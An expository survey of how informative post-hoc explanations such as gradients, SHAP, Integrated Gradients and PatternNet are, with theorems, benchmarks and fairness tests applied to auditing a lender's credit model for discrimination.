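An explanation can match the model perfectly and still be useless, as when a lender explains a refusal by repeating that the model refused. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it narrows the range of models the lender might be using.

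The auditor starts with a set of possible models, such as all linear models. The model's output for one applicant leaves only the models that give this output. The explanation then leaves only those that would also have produced the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this last step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions F can fit random labels:

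R(F) = average of [ largest value, over all f in F, of (1/n) × Σ σi f(xi) ]

The average runs over random inputs x1, …, xn and random labels σ1, …, σn, each equally likely to be −1 or 1.

Suppose a model has one input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the auditor knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. The applicant's input is 0 and their score is s. For one random point x (n = 1) with a label of 1, the largest product of label and value is s + |x|, from the line that is highest at x. With a label of −1, the largest product is −s + |x|, from the lowest line. These average to |x|, which has a mean of 0.5, so the complexity is 0.5. Once the auditor learns the slope, only one line remains, and its products with the two labels cancel, so the complexity falls to 0.

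Now suppose the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere, and that its output lies between −1 and 1. Such functions can fit any labels arbitrarily closely, so the complexity is 1. The complexity remains 1 after the auditor learns the slope at the applicant, x = 0. Günther and colleagues prove this by taking a function that fits the labels and changing it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant, so that it has the required slope there. The neighbourhood contains none of the random points, so the change does not affect the fit.

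The gradient rules out every model with a different slope at that point. The remaining models can still behave in any way elsewhere, which is why the definition measures complexity, not just whether the explanation excludes any models.

Even a model that is almost a straight line can have uninformative gradients. The function x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. If x is income, an auditor who read the slope at one point as the effect of income could get its size and sign wrong.

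Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it averages over much more of the input space. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can fit any labels at other points, using tiny boxes that avoid all those inputs, and correct the average elsewhere. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth if n is large enough.

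These results assume an honest lender and perfectly computed explanations. They also extend to several explanations, because a set of individually uninformative explanations is still uninformative.

For gradients, two kinds of extra knowledge restore the information. One is a limit on how steep the model can be, which is not enough alone, combined with a limit β on how quickly its gradient can change. With both limits, a linear prediction is wrong by at most β/2 times the squared distance from the applicant. For example, if the income coefficient is 1 and β is 0.5, raising income by 0.4 changes the score by between 0.36 and 0.44.

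The lender can instead guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then informative for any differentiable model of limited steepness, even one that behaves erratically farther away.

### Testing the exact formula against this condition

The gradient of a ReLU network can jump between regions, so no limit β holds across the whole credit network. But the gradient is constant within A's region, and the nearest boundary is 0.5 away from A. The lender could truthfully attest that the gradient is constant at any smaller distance from A.

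The theorem about attested neighbourhoods doesn't cover this case directly, because a ReLU network has no single slope at the boundaries between its linear regions. In two results that come close, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for piecewise linear models whose regions the auditor already knows. They also prove that an anchor is informative, even for trees of unlimited depth, if every input in its box receives the same decision and the box covers a positive share of the data.

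One can check the exact formula with the same definition. Suppose the auditor knows only that the score is continuous and piecewise linear, and that it lies between −1 and 1 after rescaling. Before any explanation, the complexity is 1. The coefficients alone leave it at 1, because the formula might hold only in a tiny region around the applicant. If the auditor also has the region's inequalities, every remaining model gives the same outputs inside the region, where random labels cancel on average. Outside it, the models can still fit any labels, so

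complexity after the explanation = 1 − local mass

With the local mass of 0.4 assumed earlier, A's explanation lowers the complexity from 1 to 0.6, so the exact formula passes the test as long as the explanation includes its inequalities. The amount of information equals the share of applicants in the region. In a network where nearly every person has a separate formula, an explanation might lower the complexity only from 1 to 0.999999. It would still count as informative, because the definition requires only some reduction. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

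An explanation can also pass the test without being relevant to discrimination. A's explanation is enough to determine the model's behaviour for 40% of applicants, but none of them has a = 1.

### Opposite models with identical attributions

Two properties make Integrated Gradients and SHAP attractive. They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the reference inputs. They are also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with these properties can fail to do better than guessing when used to infer how a model responds to small changes in the applicant's features.

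A small example contains most of the proof. An applicant has an income of 1, the reference income is 0, and the auditor wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise the score. The lender might be using either of these models:

| Income | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.75 | 1 − x/3 | 1 + x/3 |
| Above 0.75 | x | 2 − x |

Both are continuous, and a ReLU network with two hidden units can compute either. In both models, the score is 1 at an income of 1 and at the reference, so a complete method must give income an attribution of 0. But increasing income from 1 to 1.1 raises the score to 1.1 in model 1 and lowers it to 0.9 in model 2.

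An auditor who sees an attribution of 0 has the same probability p of answering "falling" for both models, whatever rule they use to interpret it. The answer is correct with probability 1 − p for model 1 and p for model 2. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the auditor tossed a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any two behaviours near the applicant and any attribution. They keep the chosen behaviour near the applicant and adjust the slope further away until the reference output gives the attribution they want. For models with several features, they add up one such function per feature, and linearity ensures that each attribution depends only on its own function. In the notation of statistical tests, their theorem is

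specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising the second.

The gradient distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. It succeeds because it does not depend on the reference, which causes the confusion here.

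The theorem applies only if the set of possible models is rich enough to include such piecewise linear functions, so it does not cover purely linear models. The reference data must also include values outside the range of changes that interest the auditor. Income, or a proxy such as the average house price in an applicant's postcode, easily meets this condition.

The impossibility theorem assumes features that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover a protected attribute coded as 0 or 1. It is a strong reason not to use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to predict the effect of a small change in income, but it doesn't undermine their use when the reference is the same applicant with the other value of the protected attribute.

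*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot represent even certain very simple functions that involve just one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups of features can. For a lender's data, this would favour scoring a group of related variables together over scoring each one separately.

### How far the worst case is from ordinary models

To show that attributions can fail on models not built as counterexamples, Bilodeau and colleagues first consider very simple models of the form f(x) = cx^k − x, where k is a whole number of at least 2 and c is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and with reference inputs centred on zero whose average value of x^k is between 0.5 and 1, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. With c = 1 and k = 2, for example, the slope at x = 1 is positive. But the output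 there is 0, and if the average of x² over the reference inputs is 0.6, the attribution is −0.6.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

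SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the failure is not confined to contrived models. It arose partly because the questions were about small changes rather than differences from a reference.

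*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives a more optimistic picture of what explanations can do. It counts the queries an auditor needs to find out whether changing one feature alone can ever change a decision. For a linear model, one query is enough if the lender responds with a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input that receives the opposite decision.

Suppose a lender uses the linear score x − 3a + 1.5 and refuses an applicant with x = 1 and a = 1. The closest point on the boundary between refusal and approval is x = 1.05, a = 0.85. The changes, 0.05 and −0.15, are in the same ratio as the coefficients, 1 and −3. If a had not changed, that would have proved that the model ignores this attribute.

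This guarantee fails for the credit network. A's closest boundary point is x = 0.75, a = 0.75, which shows that the attribute matters, although A's gradient does not. But for an applicant with x = 0.3 and a = 0, the closest boundary point is x = 0, a = 0. Only income changes, so an auditor who relied on the linear theorem would wrongly clear the lender.

Anchors help less in theory. In the worst case, an anchor covers only inputs that add no information beyond the decision itself, so the auditor needs about as many queries as without explanations. With more typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model of the Adult income data to the same accuracy.

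For decision trees, they used the path that an input takes through the tree as the explanation. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes, but the averages over 1,000 audits were far lower. These are the results for trees with a maximum depth of 15:

| Dataset and audited feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
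|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All three trees used the audited feature, so the auditor could stop once it appeared in a path. Confirming that a tree never uses the feature would require exploring the whole tree, and the low averages don't apply to that case.

Yadav and colleagues assume that the lender tells the truth and that the auditor knows what type of model it uses. Their results therefore don't contradict the 1/λ bound, which concerns an auditor who has to check whether the explanations are true. When the auditor can't trust the lender, explanations can lose their advantage. They calculate that verifying an anchor to within an error of Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while detecting a feature that changes the decision in a share Δ of random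 input pairs can take a number proportional to 1/Δ. They therefore recommend ignoring anchors and testing the model directly when the lender is likely to lie.

### What more access to the model changes

The 1/λ bound applies to an auditor who has to wait for applicants to turn up in a region. An auditor who can submit their own applications can generate realistic applicants inside it. By a standard inequality that Yadav and colleagues use for anchors, this auditor can estimate the local loss of one explanation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence using about 740 such queries, however few real applicants the region contains.

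An auditor can also query the model directly instead of using an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that evaluating the model at enough random points near the applicant reliably shows whether a feature affects the output, if the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations detect a meaningful effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so the method is practical for a handful of suspected proxies but not for every combination of 30 features. Testing whether a protected attribute with two values affects the output for one applicant takes only two evaluations.

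An auditor with the network's weights needs no sample, because the activation pattern determines both the formula and the region where it holds. It follows algebraically that the local loss is zero, even in a region that contains only one person. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that the only solution is an independent auditor with more access to the model.

The weights must belong to the model that makes the decisions. Yadav and colleagues point out that if the lender uses a substitute model to answer every query, no auditor can detect the substitution from the answers. They suggest that the lender give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the auditor's queries.

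## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

The theorems set limits for the worst case, but they don't establish how often explanations go wrong in ordinary trained networks. Measuring that requires knowing the right explanation, and with ordinary data nobody knows in advance which features a trained network relies on. Human judgement is a poor substitute because, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, a model may use shortcuts that differ greatly from human intuition. For example, a map that highlights the snow behind a wolf could be correct.

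To test attribution methods against a known answer, researchers build datasets in which they choose the features that predict the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* draws geometric shapes on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* and labels each picture by its shape, so the background doesn't help to predict the label. Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter protocol for text, developed by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers add words that signal the label to the training texts, confirm that the trained model uses them, and only then check whether attribution methods rank those words near the top. Without the confirmation, a method could be penalized for correctly giving a low rank to a word that the model ignored.

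The known explanation can describe either the data or the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw this distinction and choose the model. They define the importance of a component as the output for the full input minus the output with that component removed. Synthetic data makes this practical, because a researcher can delete the wings from a drawn bird without leaving a hole in the picture. However, occlusion uses the same calculation, so the benchmark probably favours methods that resemble it.

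A method that fails on such an easy problem has a defect, but success is weaker evidence that a method works. A planted signal is usually strong and clearly separate from everything else, whereas a lender's model may rely on many correlated features at once.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, start with a linear model of two features:

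feature 1 = signal + noise

feature 2 = noise

The model's task is to recover the signal, and the best solution is feature 1 minus feature 2. Feature 2 therefore has a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as feature 1's, even though it is statistically unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

For an input with a signal of 0.5 and noise of 2, the features are 2.5 and 2, and the model outputs 0.5. The gradient is 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros both give 2.5 and −2. All three methods assign a large role to the second feature, which carries no information about the answer.

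The weights depend heavily on the noise. If feature 2 were twice the noise, the best weights would be 1 and −0.5, although neither feature's relationship to the signal would have changed. Kindermans and colleagues therefore distinguish the filter, which is the list of weights, from the pattern, which describes how the features vary with the signal:

pattern = covariance of the features with the output / variance of the output

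The output here equals the signal. When the signal rises by one unit, feature 1 rises by one unit on average and feature 2 doesn't change, so the pattern is (1, 0).

Whether the weights or the pattern is the correct explanation depends on the question, though Kindermans and colleagues favor the pattern. The weights are faithful to the model, since raising feature 2 by one unit lowers the output by one. The pattern describes the data the model was trained on. An auditor checking whether a model uses a feature directly needs the weights, including those that only cancel something, like the coefficient on race in the car insurance example.

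### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

To extend the idea to deep networks, Kindermans and colleagues treat each hidden unit as a small linear model and estimate its pattern from training data. A ReLU unit needs to cancel noise only when it is on, so they estimate one pattern for inputs that switch it on and another for the rest. The first is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y])

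where x lists the unit's inputs, w its weights, and y their weighted sum before the ReLU. E is an average over all examples and E₊ an average over those with y above zero. The denominator scales the pattern so that wᵀa₊ = 1.

PatternNet then computes the gradient backward as usual, but with a₊ in place of each unit's weights, to estimate which part of the input carried the signal. PatternAttribution uses the weights multiplied by a₊, entry by entry, to estimate how much each part contributed. In the two-feature example, this product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the first feature and −1 × 0 = 0 for the second.

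They tested the method on VGG-16, a large image classifier. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. The better the estimate, the less the remainder predicts. In the higher layers, the weights did barely better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. They also replaced small patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the patches that had the highest attributions. The classifier's confidence fell fastest when the attributions came from PatternAttribution. Both results suggest that large networks use much of their weight to cancel noise, but the right explanation is known only in the two-feature example.

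### Images with known important pixels

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) presents a harder test with known answers. It uses 40,000 64×64-pixel images for each problem, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the linear problem, the classifier must tell the two shapes apart, and each shape has a fixed place. In the XOR problem, both shapes appear in every image, and the label depends on whether they have the same or opposite brightness. In a third problem, the classifier must again tell the shapes apart, but their position and rotation vary between images.

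Some backgrounds are smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. A pixel just outside a shape then carries information about the noise beneath the shape, which makes it a suppressor. Clark and colleagues count any importance assigned to such a pixel as an error, even when the model uses the pixel. Their scores therefore measure how well a method finds the signal in the data, not how faithfully it describes the model.

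In a comparison of sixteen methods on three types of model, no method was best overall. Most methods did worse when the image backgrounds were smoothed. With those backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which finds edges in the image without using the model, beat nearly every method on the XOR and moving-shape problems. The moving shapes stood out strongly from the background, which may have helped the filter.

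PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem and best of all on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved. They tend to reproduce both shapes in their usual places, which is always the right explanation in XOR. Their success on XOR is therefore weak evidence that they can explain individual predictions.

On moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds, an ordinary feedforward network was 99.5% accurate and a convolutional network 100%, but the quality of their explanations differed greatly. An auditor therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy that its explanations will be good.

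### PatternLocal

A single pattern for each unit can't describe a feature whose role changes from one input to another. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore estimate a new pattern around each input. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a local linear model with weights w, using LIME or a similar method. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates the linear model's output ỹ for each. The attribution is

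a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a setting that keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples nearby.

Their small example has two independent signals, s1 and s2, and noise d:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The label is the sign of s1 × s2, a product that a model can recover as (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The gradient of this product is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). At an input with s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, it equals (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x3 gets the largest coefficient. But the linear model's output is −x1 + x2 + 2x3 = −s1 + s2, because the noise cancels. This output has zero covariance with x3, so PatternLocal gives x3 an attribution of zero.

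That result relies on the covariances in the full dataset, although Gjølbye and colleagues state it for any round neighbourhood. Giving more weight to nearby examples changes the covariances. In Kindermans and colleagues' two-feature example, suppose the signal and noise are normally distributed with variance 1, and the weights follow a normal curve of width h around the input. The pattern is then proportional to

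(1, −1 / (1 + h²))

The suppressor's attribution is 10% the size of the first feature's when h = 3, 50% when h = 1, and 80% when h = 0.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks, PatternLocal reverts to the ordinary weights, so it can't both remove suppressors and be very local.

The width therefore needs careful tuning. Gjølbye and colleagues chose it and the other settings by comparing explanations with the known answers on a separate set of images. They tuned LIME the same way, but the plain gradient has no settings to tune. A lender's auditor has no known answers to tune against, so PatternLocal might do worse in an audit than in these tests.

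On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR problem and on moving shapes with unsmoothed noise. On moving shapes with smoothed noise, edge filters did as well or better. In a separate XOR test, smoothed noise gradually replaced independent noise, and PatternLocal's scores stayed stable while the other methods' scores got worse.

Brain scans with artificial lesions gave less favourable results. The table shows two errors, and lower is better for both. The distance error measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the outside share is the proportion of importance that falls outside them. The last two columns include only regions with an importance above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

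| Method | Distance error, all regions | Outside share, all regions | Distance error, above 0.9 | Outside share, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all regions included, PatternLocal beat only LIME. Above the threshold it had the smallest distance error, but 83% of the importance it assigned fell outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients did better on that measure, although its results varied enormously from scan to scan. PatternLocal improves on LIME here, but the paper's conclusion that it consistently outperforms existing methods is too strong.

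### Newer benchmarks for tables and hand-built models

Tabular data is closer than images to the data a lender uses. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with a known attribution for every example, under linear rules, nonlinear rules with few relevant features, and rules in which features interact. It also introduces a fast variant of gradient times input, which assigned a smaller share of importance to noise features than the methods it was compared with on every synthetic benchmark. This result is encouraging for local linear methods, but noise features are an easier test than suppressors, which a model has to use to predict well.

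*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models whose formulas are known, much like the credit network, and calculates the correct attributions relative to a reference input. The benchmark can reveal errors in a method's arithmetic, but it does not test the choice of reference input.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used their removal-based answers to test nine common methods on black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations. PatternLocal and AGOP-IxG have the best recent results among local linear methods, but those results come from the papers that introduced the methods. Results from independent researchers would be more convincing.

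### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A researcher can also test an explanation by destroying what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned.

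Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses gradients to combine the outputs of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map. It did not change the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU on the way back, producing sharp, attractive pictures. Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network was random, because both methods multiply by the input, but the signs of their values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

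In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned what digits look like.

Activation patterns help explain why such maps look plausible. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units among the nine around it. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradient differs. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter is random.

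Later work weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the conclusions for images did not carry over directly to text. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so the earlier failure depended partly on the task.

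Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the usual score rewards low visual similarity between the maps from before and after randomization, so random noise scores extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to their accuracy.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so the explanation should still mark the patch as unimportant. In tests that blurred parts of the image and measured the change in the prediction, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although the randomisation test had ranked it below both.

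An explanation that stays the same when every layer of the network is randomised deserves suspicion. One that changes passes this test, but the bar is very low, since a list of numbers drawn at random each time would pass too.

### Selecting units by their contribution

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, tried to get a steadier gradient by using only the hidden units that matter most for one input. An earlier approach searched for the smallest set of units that preserves the output. Removing units can switch on others that were off, so that search may select units that did not contribute to the original prediction. To demonstrate this, Khakzar and colleagues built a version of the search designed to make this mistake, and about 69% of the units it selected had been off.

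The paper's own method scores each unit by its output times the slope of the prediction with respect to that output, or by Integrated Gradients applied to the unit. A unit that is off scores zero. The method keeps the highest-scoring units and holds all others at their current values. The gradient of the resulting function is called the pathway gradient.

This reduced network is provably linear in a ball around the input. The ball's radius is the distance to the nearest boundary of a kept unit, which is the smallest value of |z| / |∇z| over the kept units, where z is a unit's input and |∇z| is the length of its gradient. Every kept unit is on, so the radius is above zero. Units held constant can't switch, so their boundaries don't limit the radius.

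The proof does not establish faithfulness to the original network. For applicant A, the first hidden unit scores 1 and the second, which is off, scores 0. Keeping only the first unit gives "score = x", which is linear within a distance of 1. The original network's formula changes at a distance of 0.5, where the second unit switches on. The reduced network has a larger ball because it omits this boundary, which is the one an auditor most needs to know about. At x = 1 and a = 0.9, the reduced network gives a score of 1, but the original gives −0.2.

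Khakzar and colleagues report that the pathway gradient passes the randomisation test. When they removed the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed, the pathway gradient did considerably better than the same scoring rules applied directly to pixels. In a third test, which took 105 rounds of training, they removed the most important pixels, retrained the network, and checked whether its accuracy fell. The pathway gradient roughly matched GradCAM. None of these tests compares the explanation with a known right answer, so they are better evidence that the method finds useful pixels than that it describes what the network computes.

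### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

An auditor may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after planting a shortcut in one class. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were stripes and a blurred background.

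To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as reliant if more than 85% of those images switched to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class. They then measured how closely each explanation of a tagged image resembled a map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match:

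| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, reliant model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the gradient matched the tag better in the normal model. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

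Images without the tag are harder to audit because the map has nothing to highlight. Gradient maps of these images did differ between hand X-ray models that relied on the tag and normal ones, with a similarity of only 0.37. But an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and a difference between the maps does not identify the missing tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can't conclusively detect an unknown shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective at this task and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on it.

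Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected these models, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on a concept that the user names in advance.

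In a lending audit, a proxy that nobody has thought of is much like an unknown shortcut, and these experiments give little reason to expect that a local explanation will reveal it.

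## Reading a coefficient on a protected attribute

An auditor who already suspects a particular attribute can read its coefficient in each applicant's local linear model. Neither a zero coefficient nor a large one is enough to show whether the model discriminates. An attribute that has no coefficient at all can still affect decisions through other features.

### Flipping the attribute

A flip test changes the protected attribute of one input, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the prediction changes. In the credit network, the flip lowers applicant A's score from 1 to −0.5, which is a refusal, even though A's coefficient is 0. For applicant B, it changes the score by 1.5, half of what the coefficient of −3 predicts.

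Coefficients also misidentify the people whose decisions depend on a. Everyone with a = 0 has a coefficient of 0 and everyone with a = 1 has a coefficient of −3, whatever their income. In the flip test, the decision changes for people in both groups, but only for those with incomes above 0 and up to 1.5. Two applicants with a = 1 both have a coefficient of −3, but if x = 2 the applicant is approved either way, and if x = −1 the applicant is refused either way.

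The test does not require access to the model's weights, but the protected attribute must be one of the model's inputs. It covers only the applicants the auditor tries, so a proof is needed to show that no possible applicant's decision would change.

### When the attribute is not an input

If the lender deletes the second hidden unit, the network no longer uses a, so flipping a has no effect. Income can still act as a proxy for a, however. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) therefore pairs each applicant with a similar person from the other group and looks for pairs that receive different decisions. It chooses the pairs to minimize the total difference within them (an "optimal transport" mapping).

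Suppose three applicants with a = 0 have incomes of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and three with a = 1 have incomes of −0.1, 0.5 and 1.1. If the auditor measures difference by squared distance, the best pairing matches the lowest income in one group with the lowest in the other, and so on up. The reduced network refuses the applicant with an income of −0.1 and approves the counterpart with 0.3, while the two applicants in each of the other pairs get the same decision. The auditor has therefore found someone who may be worse off because of group membership, even though the network does not receive a as an input.

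Black and colleagues use the term "flipset" for the people who receive a different decision from their counterparts in the other group. Some of them do better than their counterparts and some do worse. If these two subsets are the same size, the groups have equal approval rates, but people within a group may still be treated unfairly. In a synthetic hiring dataset, the women who did better than their male counterparts had much longer hair than the women who did worse.

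The pairing depends on how the auditor measures similarity, and a different decision within a pair doesn't prove discrimination. In the same dataset, the women who did worse had much less work experience than their counterparts, and an employer might be able to justify the different decisions on that basis.

A local linear model can also reveal a proxy if the auditor knows how the permitted features vary with the attribute. By the chain rule, the auditor multiplies each feature's coefficient by the feature's rate of change with the attribute and adds the products. If income falls by 0.4 when a rises by 1, the reduced network's indirect effect for someone with a positive income is 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to a simulated hiring model that uses education and hair length but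 not gender. In the simulation, women's hair is 8 units longer on average, so the coefficient on hair length implies a large indirect effect of gender.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) looked for such effects in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Alcarva used postcode clusters and surnames to estimate which applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group, and states that the models did not receive this estimate. A logistic regression nevertheless approved members of the group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, below the common warning threshold of 0.8. Among creditworthy applicants, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the group.

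A ReLU network with two hidden layers ranked applicants by risk more accurately than the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 compared with 0.734, but its ratio was only 0.58. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Reweighting the training examples to balance outcomes between groups raised the logistic regression's ratio to 0.85 and lowered its AUC by only 0.011.

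Some of these figures contradict each other. Alcarva's list of coefficients for the logistic regression includes +0.36 on the group estimate, which contradicts the statement that the models did not use that estimate. The reported gap in approval rates of 5.7 percentage points, with a ratio of 0.67, implies approval rates of about 12% and 17%. A model that refused so many people could not reach the reported accuracy of 78.5% when only 15.2% default. The study is therefore weak evidence about the size of proxy effects in lending, although the paired incomes above prove that such effects can occur.

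### A coefficient that corrects a measurement

Suppose a lender's records understate the incomes of people with a = 1 by 0.4, perhaps because they leave out informal work. Recorded income is x = true income − 0.4a, so the formula "score = x + 0.4a" ranks everyone by true income. An auditor who demanded a coefficient of zero on a would lower the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group by 0.4. The attribute works like a suppressor feature, which cancels an error in another feature.

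Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted whether 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Family history is a known risk factor. Black participants had higher cancer rates than White participants, but were less likely to report a family history of the disease and more likely to say they did not know their family history. The lack of a recorded family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants.

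The model without race multiplied the predicted odds of cancer by 1.26 for anyone who reported a family history. It underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues included race in the model, the multiplier became 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants, and the predictions matched actual cancer rates better in both groups. The share of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk, who would be more likely to get screening, rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall AUC improved slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613.

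The coefficient on race in this model depends on whether the patient has a reported family history. Being Black multiplies the predicted odds by 1.38 for patients without one and by about 0.78 for patients with one. Local explanations would therefore show race raising one patient's predicted risk and lowering another's, and an auditor couldn't tell from either sign whether the model was fair.

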